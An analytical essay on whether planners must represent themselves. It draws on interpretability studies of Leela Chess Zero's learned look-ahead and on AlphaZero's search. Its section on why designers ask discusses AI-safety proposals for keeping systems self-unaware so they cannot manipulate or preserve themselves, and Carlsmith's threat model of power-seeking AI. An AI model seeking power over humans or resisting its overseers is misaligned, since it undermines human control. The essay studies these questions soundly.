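# Whether representing one's own future actions amounts to self-representation

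## What a plan contains, and what would make it about the planner

Planning is choosing a course of action before any of it happens. People plan trips, chess programs plan several moves deep, and some animals seem to plan where they will feed. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) defines planning as generating a representation of an action sequence that fits a given goal and situation, without trial and error in the real world. The actions in the sequence are the planner's own. Some people in philosophy, AI safety and the study of animal minds have inferred from this, in various forms, that anything able to plan must represent itself.

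Suppose a route-finder holds a street map and, given a start and a destination, outputs "left, left, right". A second route-finder also stores the width of the van it steers, 2.1 metres, and rejects a lane 1.9 metres wide. Both represent future actions, but only the second has an internal state that stands for a fact about the vehicle.

Whether the van's width is a fact about the planner depends on where the planner ends. If the program runs inside a driverless van, and van and program count as one system, then the width is one of the planner's own properties, as your shoulder width is one of yours. If the program runs on a rented server in another city, the van is only something it directs, and the facts about the planner concern its memory, its processor and the time it has to search. A dispatcher's program might store the widths of forty vans without any of those vans being part of it.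 The number 2.1 doesn't settle where the planner ends, so we have to specify what the planner is before asking whether anything represents it.

*Plan content* is the actions in a plan, the states they lead to, and their order. The *planner* is the system that makes the plan, considered as a thing with properties, limits and a location in the world. A *self-representation* is an internal state that stands for the planner, or for a fact about it, and that could be wrong.

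"Left, left, right" is pure plan content, but which way "left" is depends on which way the vehicle is facing. "North on Mill Street", by contrast, would send every vehicle the same way. The first plan has *implicit self-relativity*, meaning that its information is organised from the planner's viewpoint but no part of it stands for the planner. This is easy to mistake for self-representation, because a person reading the plan supplies the missing vehicle without noticing.

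An *indexical* is a word or mental state whose reference depends on who uses it, or when or where they use it, such as "I", "now" and "here". A *role* is a position that different occupants can fill, such as "the player whose turn it is" or "the vehicle on this route". A state can track a role without tracking who fills it. If the plain route-finder gives the same three turns to a van, a taxi and a cyclist, its plan has a slot for a vehicle but no information about any particular vehicle.

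The inference from planning to self-representation can fail at an even earlier step, because some planners do not represent their own future actions at all. Arakawa lists four representations that planning involves: the current situation, the goal, the applicable actions and the results of actions. The list does not include the planner, although the current situation may well include the planner's position. Arakawa adds that the actions need not be explicit. If a system represents the result it is aiming for, a policy (a rule or learned habit that maps situations to actions) can produce the action without the system ever representing that action. For example, a route-finder can output a string of junctions and leave the turning to a steering controller.

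### Why designers ask

Some proposals for safe AI would keep a capable problem solver ignorant of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which Steven Byrnes labelled preliminary brainstorming, describes a system that learns to predict data about the world and answers questions from what it has learned. The system does not have itself, any part of itself or any consequence of itself "as specially-flagged entities in its world model". It might learn from news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but nothing in its model would mark that project as "me". Byrnes argued that manipulation and self-preservation are impossible for a system that does not know it is a calculation running on a physical machine.

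His example of the opposite was an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by acting and receiving rewards. He counted it as self-aware because it has "a special concept of 'its own actions'" in its models. By this standard the plain route-finder would arguably qualify too, since "left" represents an action for it to take, unlike "one-way street".

Byrnes seems to have used a stricter standard in the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, where he discussed a chess-playing program. He wrote that all the program's foresight runs through causal pathways inside "Algorithm Land", where a clever move is a chess move, and none of it runs through the real world, where the same move is transistors switching. He saw little to worry about there. He also tied self-awareness to knowing that the two realms are related. A chess program that searches ahead has to distinguish its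 own moves from its opponent's, which makes it self-aware by the post's standard, but it doesn't meet the comment's standard because it doesn't know that the realms are related.

Another commenter objected that nobody knows how to build a powerful predictor that reliably lacks a self-model, or how to tell in advance whether they have avoided one. Byrnes corrected two of his examples in response to criticism, then replaced the post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which now includes a note that he is no longer excited about the direction.

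Under another proposal, STEM AI, designers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays within them. The main purpose is to keep the system from modeling humans, and the restriction would presumably also keep it from modeling its own hardware and circumstances. But solving hard engineering problems probably takes planning, and if planning involved self-representation, the restriction could not fully prevent the system from representing itself.

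Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats planning and awareness of one's situation as separate properties. A system engages in what he calls agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to work out which actions would serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves, counts as a planner by his definition of planning. So does the Go program AlphaGo, but Carlsmith says it lacks strategic awareness because its models do not extend beyond the Go board.

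This division is sensible, but it doesn't answer the question about self-representation. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if what it does is close enough to planning that treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour. His argument doesn't depend on whether any internal state of AlphaGo represents AlphaGo. Strategic awareness also requires far more than self-representation. A driverless van that stores its own width represents itself in a small way, but it isn't strategically aware.

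### What makes a token stand for its owner

Byrnes's phrase "specially-flagged" leaves open what the flag consists in. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, worked out an answer for an imaginary robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. (They took their cue from the philosopher John Perry's shopper, the starting point of a debate over whether acting requires a thought about oneself.)

The robot JP-B4 has a knowledge base with two rules. Anything that leaks oil needs repair, and anything that needs repair and is not at the repair shop has to get there. The procedure for getting it there is to find the robot with the given name, grab it and tow it. Suppose the sentence "I am leaking oil" is added to the knowledge base. JP-B4 searches for something named "I", fails to find it, and goes on leaking, even though the sentence is true and contains the indexical.

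An added branch could make the robot drive to the repair shop if the name is "JP-B4" and otherwise find, grab and tow. "JP-B4 is leaking oil" would then send the robot to the shop. Anderson and Perlis also give the robot a language module that uses "I" flawlessly in conversation, but the word still plays no part in getting the robot repaired. They conclude that "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient. How a token connects to the machinery that produces action is what matters.

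By their definition, a token is a self-representation for JP-B4 if and only if it meets three criteria: JP-B4 represents with it, it represents JP-B4, and any action JP-B4 takes on an object under that token is in fact performed on JP-B4. A description such as "the robot nearest the exit" might meet the first two and fail the third, since JP-B4 could set off to tow the robot nearest the exit without registering that it is that robot. The amount of detail is irrelevant, since JP-B4 might store much better information about its colleague KQ-C5 than about itself, and "KQ-C5" would still represent somebody else.

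A system needs such a token when it must respond differently to the same information depending on whom the information concerns. Anderson and Perlis imagine a rescue team whose robots all have access to one another's knowledge bases. A train is rushing at JP-B4, while KQ-C5 must keep still to avoid a prowling tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without labelling whom each concerns, JP-B4 may stay still and be hit by the train, and KQ-C5 may run and be mauled by the tiger. The converse matters more for planners. A route-finder that only ever serves one van never has to distinguish that van's width from another's, so its width field needs no marker of whose width it is.

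The paper also explains how information could come to be stored under the right token. If the robot is at the origin of its own coordinate system, every location it perceives is already relative to it. A simple rule can then file whatever object contains the origin under "JP-B4". The coordinates alone are implicitly self-relative, since every distance depends on where the robot is but no element stands for the robot. The filing rule adds that element. The scheme works less well when the camera moves or part of the body is out of view, so Anderson and Perlis add joint-angle sensors, which measure only that robot. Such a sensor can be wrong about the angle of the arm, but unless its wires are crossed, the arm it measures is always the robot's own.

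The criterion about action does not fit most planners in the AI literature well. A route-finder that outputs turns, or a network that outputs chess moves, never acts on itself. Such a planner trivially meets the criterion if it is taken literally, because there are no self-directed actions that could go wrong. If the criterion instead requires the right connections to control, an experimenter has nothing to test. For these systems, we need a test of how a state affects the plan.

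### Three questions for every case

The questions below are this reference's own, and it puts them to each case in turn.

1. Does any internal state vary with facts about the planner while the task stays fixed?
2. Does changing that state change the plan?
3. Could that state be wrong about the planner?

These questions closely resemble four conditions that *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) treats as jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Information here is mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known.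 The information condition is easy to meet. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink, because nobody uses it for anything related to ink. None of the four conditions mentions error, so the list above includes a question about it.

Suppose we replace the 2.1-metre van with a motorbike and keep the streets, start and destination the same. Nothing changes in the plain route-finder. In the one with a width field, the field changes, assuming something updates it, and the plan now goes down the narrow lane. If a mechanic instead fits wider mirrors to the van and nobody updates the field, the stored width is false and the van scrapes a wall. If the planner is the driverless van, the field varies with the planner, changes the plan and can be wrong about the planner, so the answer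 to all three questions is yes. If the planner is the server, the field still changes the plan, but it varies with the van and can only be wrong about the van, so it is not a self-representation.

The question about error rules out many states that the other two do not. Suppose the server overheats and the processor slows down, so the program checks fewer routes before its deadline and produces a worse plan. The processor's temperature is an internal state of the planner, it varies while the task stays fixed, and changing it changes the plan. But a temperature isn't wrong about anything. It limits the planner, but the planner doesn't thereby represent that limit. A stored estimate of how many routes the program can check per second would be a representation, because it could become wrong if the processor overheated.

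Applying the condition "while the task stays fixed" requires a judgement about what belongs to the task. If a programmer deleted every lane narrower than 2.1 metres from the plain route-finder's map, it would produce the same routes as the route-finder with the width field. The width limit would then be part of the task, and switching to the motorbike would not change the map. Two planners can therefore produce identical plans although only one of them represents the width of its vehicle. Telling them apart requires either changing the vehicle or examining how the planners work internally.

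### Looking inside a network

One can look up the width field in a hand-written program, but a trained neural network has no labelled fields, only *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have two main ways to find out what information these carry, and they have used both to gather evidence that Leela Chess Zero, a chess network, encodes its future moves.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each record with the fact (say, the width of the vehicle) and train the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about width, but this does not show that the network uses that information. The width was in the input, and traces of an input can persist in a layer even if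 later computation ignores them. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls this a general problem for probing, because probing relies on information, meaning activity that correlates with something upstream, and not on what the activity does downstream. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the further worry that a complex probe may itself infer features that the network never uses.

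One remedy is to intervene on the representation the probe has found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers take a direction v, such as the weights of a trained linear probe, and add a multiple of it to the activations h during a run, so that the network continues from h + αv. If this consistently shifts the behaviour in question, it is evidence that the representation influences the behaviour, but not a full explanation, since the intervention may disturb several features at once.

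*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to see whether the output depends on them. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a language model. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". In a third run, the experimenter gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. For a route-finding network, the two inputs would be a wide van and a narrow one on the same streets. If a patch from the narrow van's run sends the wide van down the lane, the patched state carries information about the van's width and the plan depends on it. A patch can be as large as a layer or as small as a neuron (*Addressing divergent representations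 from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

A patch that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes it to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that redundant circuits may preserve the output when one of them is patched, and that a copied value may be incompatible with the run it is inserted into. It recommends choosing inputs that differ only in the relevant respect and patching unrelated states as a control.

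Experimenters can use probes to address the question about variation and patching to address the question about the plan. To answer the question about error, they have to make the state and the fact disagree, for example by widening the van without updating the state, and then check which width the plan fits.

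## Leela Chess Zero: a chess network that encodes its future moves

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves in a given position, with a search program, which explores what could follow from those moves before the engine plays. Programmers wrote the search to look ahead, but they did not write look-ahead into the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network had learned some anyway. They removed the search and studied the *policy network*, which gives a probability for each legal move. They found that in some difficult positions the network encodes a move that its side would make two turns later, and that its choice of present move depends on that information.

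Learning to encode future moves would have helped the network match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, which is what it was trained to do. The network also plays well. A slightly smaller Leela policy network, running on its own as a bot, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Leela's activations therefore contain information about planned moves that no programmer put there, and we can ask whether they also contain information about Leela itself.

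### The network and the puzzles

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the 64 squares of the board, as a language model processes a sequence of words or word fragments, and at each layer it has a separate set of 768 activations for each square. Each layer also has 24 attention heads, components that move information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using the activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

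Strong play doesn't prove look-ahead. A network could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, purely from the shape on the board, without computing what happens next. The team therefore wanted positions where rules of thumb fail. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides, at least three moves long. (A move here is one turn by one player, so the 1st and 3rd moves belong to the same side.)

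They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves more than a 10% chance. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because there is little reason to expect a network to represent a correct line it doesn't find. They required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, since the 3rd move would otherwise depend on the reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

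In one position, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where Black's only response is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Anything that only counts pieces would reject the knight move because it gives away a knight.

### Evidence that the 3rd move affects the 1st

For activation patching, the team generated small changes to each puzzle's board, such as an extra pawn or a displaced piece. They kept a change that pushed Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly affected the smaller network. In the knight puzzle, the altered board differs at h6. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original, and measured the drop in the right move's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

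In the early layers, patching the altered square, the only one where the two inputs differ, had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the target square of the 3rd move stood out. In the late layers, the largest effect came from patching the target square of the 1st move, where the network scores that move. In the knight puzzle, these squares are h6, h4 and g6, in that order. Averaged over all the puzzles, patching the 3rd-move target square in layer 10 cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, and these maxima averaged only 0.55.

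If h4 matters to the knight move, something has to carry information from h4 to g6. One attention head, L12H12 (the 12th head in the 12th layer), seems to carry much of it. Patching its output had a larger average effect than patching any other head's. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and the whole network computes about 1.5 million for each position. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that brings information from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target. When the team set that single weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

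Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move in the line to an earlier one. They also looked for heads that move information forward, from a future move to its consequences. Many heads have weights that follow how a particular piece moves. By inspecting examples, they found 22 such *piece-movement heads* for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. A rook head could, in principle, pass on which squares a rook on h4 would attack before any rook has moved there.

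To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information out of the 3rd-move target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes the 3rd move. They left open the connection to that piece's starting square, so that the network could still encode the move but not its consequences. The test used puzzles whose best line continues after the 3rd move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

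So the 3rd-move target square holds something the network needs, but patching alone doesn't reveal whether it is the identity of the move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. Given the target square of the 1st move, the probe scores each square y as a candidate target for the 3rd:

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁ + c

Here h_y is the vector of activations on square y, h₁ is the vector on the first move's target square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe's answer is the square with the highest score. Using activations from after layer 12, the probe predicted the correct square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The probe alone therefore can't account for most of the correct answers.

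I find the case for look-ahead convincing, in the sense that the network uses information about a later move to choose its present one, but the evidence covers a narrow range of chess. Because of the filtering, the opponent captures on the 1st move's target square in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining puzzles, the effects are generally much weaker, and zeroing the crucial weight in L12H12 does less than zeroing all the others. Jenner and colleagues add that they haven't described the algorithm, that they tested only one line of play per position, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do.

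### Longer lines, and two lines at once

Earlier work on this network was limited to one short line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked further ahead and found traces of the 5th and 7th moves of the best line, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Probe accuracy falls with distance, and for the 7th move it is low, though still higher than for a probe on a random network. Patching the 7th-move square has a small effect, and Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

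Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a square, which strongly affects how much a future move matters. The effect is strong when the opponent has just captured on the square where the solver last moved and the solver's next move goes elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. It is moderate when all three moves land on different squares, and weak when the solver's next move lands where the opponent just moved. The same ordering holds for moves 3 to 5 and roughly for moves 5 to 7. Head L12H12 also follows this ordering and matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active when the line doesn't.

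Cruz takes the repetition as a sign that the network applies one general mechanism at several depths. That's reasonable, but the mechanism depends so much on whether two moves share a square that it also looks rather like a collection of learned patterns.

The experiment on alternative lines is more informative. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela splits its probability between two first moves, each leading to a clear continuation, and where the first and third moves of both lines land on four different squares. Only about 600 qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is what we'd expect if the network compares two futures and the patch disrupts one of them. The groups Cruz plotted were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and in at least half of the puzzles the two first moves were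 not evenly matched.

Cruz says the work cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Leela is relevant to the claim that planners must represent themselves only to the extent that its look-ahead counts as planning. If the network only matches patterns, it isn't a planner, and the absence of a self-representation in it would be no objection to the claim.

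### Lines the network encodes and does not play

A network can also encode the right line and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network, which they put at about 95 million parameters. For each layer, they cancelled the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations on to the output to get a complete set of move probabilities. The resulting players get stronger with depth, from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 2268 for the full network. In many puzzles, however, the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but no longer does at the end. They called these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

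Look-ahead appears to be intact in these puzzles. A probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again reduces the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it lowers the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The correct move usually begins a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles the network's late layers replace it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used scoring terms from the chess engine Stockfish to measure how strongly each layer favours moves that improve, for example, the safety of the player's own king, and found that late layers favour safety more. They then added a vector to the activations at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten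 puzzles. They call this tendency a safety prior, a preference that suits most positions in training but leads to the wrong move in these puzzles.

The king is a piece on the board, and checkmate ends the game without affecting the network, so a preference for keeping one's king safe only resembles self-preservation.

The causal tests cover only one network, and the Stockfish terms are proxies for whatever the network computes. Sandmann and colleagues don't explain how the late layers implement the preference. Still, the result shows that an encoded future move is not necessarily a forecast of what Leela will do, because in a forgotten puzzle the activations encode the 3rd move of a line that the network doesn't play.

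### Following one move through the whole network

While the work above examined particular squares and attention heads, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to decompose all the layers of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained substitutes for its layers, which rebuild each layer's output from only 30 active *features* per square, out of 16,384. People can often name what activates a feature, such as an opponent's knight on the square. By removing features one at a time, the team found which ones affect the probability of a given move and how those features affect each other.

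In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an opponent's rook defends, and it is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its g7 activation to h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, as if the rook now defended h7. Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, almost exactly the same effect as taking the pawn itself off the board.

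The team also retraced a mate in two that closely resembles Jenner and colleagues' example, with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, and another feature carries this information back to g6. This is good corroboration because it comes from a different network and method. Rival moves mostly rely on separate features. For the two most probable moves in a position, the 100 most influential features of each overlap by 7% on average, compared with 0.17% expected by chance. This fits Cruz's evidence that the network handles alternative lines in parallel.

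The substitute layers are imperfect copies, and some account for little more than 60% of the variation in the original layer's output. Lin and colleagues studied only one architecture and report that some features remain hard to interpret.

### Whether any of this represents Leela

The planner here is the policy network, a fixed set of weights that turns a position into move probabilities. If we also count the search program and the computer as parts of the planner, there are more facts a state might represent, such as how many positions the search has time to explore.

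*Does any internal state vary with facts about the planner while the task stays fixed?* Every state described above varies with the board, but changing the board also changes the task. For some facts about the engine, the network's design nearly guarantees that the answer is no. Its input covers the pieces, castling rights, a few counters and, in the original version, the seven preceding positions. It doesn't include the computer or the search budget, so the same input produces the same activations whether the search will explore ten positions or ten million. The earlier positions might contain hints about how well someone has been playing, but Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy to work without them, and Cruz used that copy.

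Representations of facts about the weights are harder to rule out. For instance, Leela tends to miss certain sacrifices, and the network could in principle represent that tendency. An ordinary probe wouldn't find such a representation, because the tendency is the same on every run.

One test is whether changing that state changes the plan. The encoded moves pass easily, since patching h4 changes the probability of the knight move. But the patch changes the content of the plan, which is information about a rook, a square and what follows from putting the rook there.

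*Could that state be wrong about the planner?* When Lin and colleagues copied the rook feature to h7, they made a state that was wrong about the board, not the planner. It is less clear whether the encoded 3rd move could be wrong about Leela. It could be a conditional prediction of what Leela would do if the knight move and the capture had already happened. Forgotten puzzles count against reading "rook to h4" as an unconditional prediction, which would be false whenever Leela plays something else, because in those puzzles the activations encode the line but Leela doesn't enter it.

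The existing puzzle sets can't separate that reading from a simpler one, on which the activations encode the best move for whoever is playing this side. All the main sets include only puzzles in which Leela, on reaching the later position, would probably find the best move. The best move and Leela's move are therefore the same. (The input, too, describes the pieces as the mover's and the opponent's, which identifies a role and not an occupant.)

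An obvious next step is to collect positions where Leela gets the 1st move right but would get the 3rd wrong, and to see which 3rd move a probe finds. If the probe finds the best move, that would count against the conditional prediction. If it finds Leela's mistake, that still wouldn't establish self-representation. A network that misjudges rook endings will misjudge them both when looking ahead and when it reaches them, so the same mistake can appear twice without any state that represents the network.

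A better experiment would give the planner a limitation that applies in only some games. Engineers could train a copy of Leela, with the position history restored, inside an engine that is faulty in half of its games. In those games, whenever the network chooses a rook move, the engine would play a random legal move instead. The knight sacrifice on g6 wins with a working engine, but with a faulty one it probably just loses a knight, because the rook is unlikely to reach h4. The recent positions would give the network some evidence about which engine it has.

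Researchers could then hold the current board fixed, vary the history, and train a probe to detect the fault. They could patch the activations the probe identifies from a faulty game into a sound one and check whether the sacrifice becomes less likely. To test for misrepresentation, they could pair a sound engine with the history of a faulty game. If the network now avoided a sacrifice that would have worked, and the patched state was responsible, that state would misrepresent the engine. If we count the network and engine as one system, as with the driverless van and its program, the state would be a self-representation.

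Disabling parts of the network is easier, and several of these teams have already done it. They measured the effect on the chosen move, but not whether later layers contained information about the damage. Almost any damage will alter later activations, so a probe could probably detect it. That finding would be interesting only if the network used the information to adjust for the damage, and if a false signal of damage produced the same adjustment.

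*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) takes another approach, varying a network's skill level while its weights stay fixed. As the Elo rating rises, the attention layers that matter for knight forks lie deeper. The rating presumably describes the kind of player whose moves the network should produce, which is again a role. It isn't a fact about the weights, because it can change while they stay the same.

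None of the four Leela papers reports a test for a state that represents the network itself, so the absence of such a state from their findings is weak evidence that there isn't one. Lin and colleagues come closest to a general survey, and the features they list concern pieces, squares, captures, threats, piece movement and the predicted result. But they interpreted each feature by looking at the board positions that activate it most, and checked a subset against rules written in chess terms. A feature about the network would fit none of those rules and would most likely be among the features they couldn't interpret.

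## AlphaZero's self-play: one network choosing both sides' moves

Leela's developers took their training method from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a learned network with a search program. People wrote the search program, so we can read its code to see what it computes, without probes or patches. It handles both sides' future moves in the same way. If encoding a future move were enough to represent the planner, AlphaZero would represent its opponent as itself whenever it encoded one of the opponent's future moves.

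### Training and search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with random weights and gave the program no knowledge of each game beyond its rules. The network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ is the network's weights, p contains a probability for each move, and v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

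To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves, favouring those with a high probability, few previous visits and good average values. At the end of the path, the network evaluates the position, and the search adds that value to the averages for the moves along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it.

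The program chose moves for both players this way. After each game it had a result z and, for every position, the search's visit proportions π, and it adjusted the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small. After training for nine hours on 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game using the same method. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong.

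AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated its training games with the best player found so far. A newer version replaced that player only after beating it by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero keeps a single network and always uses the latest weights. In training, the opponent is therefore the same system, but the search doesn't depend on this, since Silver and colleagues ran the same kind of search against Stockfish.

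### A two-move example

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a position worth 0.6 to the player about to move is worth −0.6 to the other player. The value therefore has to change sign at each turn. For a search that always takes the best option, the rule is

v(s) = max over moves of −v(next state)

Suppose a player can choose between moves A and B. Move A allows two replies, worth 0.6 and −0.1 to the opponent. Move B allows two others, worth 0.2 and 0.1. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth 0.6, so A is worth −0.6 to the player. The best reply to B is worth 0.2, so B is worth −0.2. The player therefore chooses B. Both sides follow the same rule, which is to choose the move worth the most to the side making it.

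AlphaZero averages the evaluations of all the positions it has visited below a move, rather than taking a strict maximum. If it visited the replies equally often, A would average −0.25 and B −0.15. But the search gradually concentrates on the stronger replies. If those received nine in ten visits, the averages would be −0.53 and −0.19, closer to the values from the strict rule. Silver and colleagues explain that averaging tends to cancel errors in the network's evaluations, whereas a strict maximum passes the largest errors up the tree. Either method uses the same calculation for both sides.

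### Exchanging the seats

Suppose AlphaZero is playing White against Stockfish, must choose between moves A and B, and plays B after searching. If Stockfish had White in the same position and AlphaZero's search were run on it anyway, the search would again prefer B. Every number in the search tree can be the same in both cases, because the tree doesn't record which side AlphaZero is playing.

In the first game, AlphaZero has White, so the 1st, 3rd and 5th moves in its search tree would be its own, and the 2nd, 4th and 6th would be Stockfish's. For each move, the program stores a probability, a visit count and an average value, and it uses the same network to compute them. If the entry for the 3rd move represents AlphaZero merely because it encodes a future move, then so does the entry for the 2nd. The search would thus represent Stockfish as AlphaZero on every second turn. That would be correct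 in self-play but false against Stockfish, even though the numbers could be identical. It is simpler to say that the entries represent moves and their consequences without specifying who makes them.

In a game against Stockfish, AlphaZero's search uses one network to forecast both players' moves. Its preferred 3rd move in the tree is a forecast of what AlphaZero will play there, which can be wrong because AlphaZero will search again from that position and may choose differently. One could therefore object that the search contains a model of AlphaZero, in the form of its own network. But the same network forecasts the 2nd move, which is Stockfish's, and nobody would call it a representation of Stockfish for that reason. Both forecasts succeed to the extent that the players find good moves.

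AlphaZero plays more erratically in training than in matches, but its search handles later moves by the same rule in both. In training games, it sometimes plays moves its search has seldom visited, and it adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root, the position from which the search starts. In matches, it always plays its most-visited move. The rule for later moves has no term for how erratically AlphaZero will choose when it reaches them. The value estimates may reflect erratic play, since the network learned them from the results of training games, but both sides in those games were equally erratic.

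The search tree fails the first of the three questions because its entries don't vary with AlphaZero's seat or its way of choosing moves, as long as the position and the weights stay the same. Retraining the network would change the entries, but only by altering the machinery that calculates them, as the overheated processor changed the route. Changing an entry can change the chosen move, so the tree passes the second question. It fails the third because an entry that overrates a sacrifice is wrong about the position, not about AlphaZero.

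### The player to move

A defender of self-representation might point out that the input does distinguish the two players. AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of grids, with separate grids for the current player's pieces and the opponent's, and the program orients the board to the current player. Leela's input is similar. Jenner and colleagues describe 12 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, where the sides are "player" and "opponent" instead of White and Black. The program rotates the board so that the current player's side is always in the same part of the input. Leela therefore doesn't have to learn each tactic separately for White and Black. Its evaluation is also relative to the current player, giving that player's chances of winning, drawing and losing.

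Leela's engineers supply a distinction between "mine" and "yours" in the input, whereas a network trained only on lists of moves would have to learn one. But the labels swap after every move, so a knight labeled "mine" in one position is labeled "yours" in the next.

"The player to move" is a role that AlphaZero, Stockfish or a person can fill, so the label doesn't identify who is playing. AlphaZero's input also contains the mover's colour, but "White" is a role that any of them can fill too.

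The root is a better candidate. In a match, AlphaZero searches when it has to move and then makes the move the search selects, so "the player" at the root always refers to AlphaZero, just as the origin of a robot's coordinate system refers to the robot. But this depends on when somebody starts the search. If a chess fan uses the program to analyse a game from 1851, "the player" at the root refers to one of the people who played that game, although the program runs exactly as before. This is implicit self-relativity, because only the circumstances determine whether the player to move is AlphaZero.

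### Why the opponent's moves matter less in Leela's network

The search treats both sides' moves symmetrically, but researchers have found less symmetry inside Leela's network. Patching the square of the solver's next move can ruin the network's choice, but Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply. They checked that this wasn't just because the first two moves often land on the same square. Cruz extended the result to longer lines and found no group of puzzles in which a distinct 2nd or 4th move had a significant direct effect.

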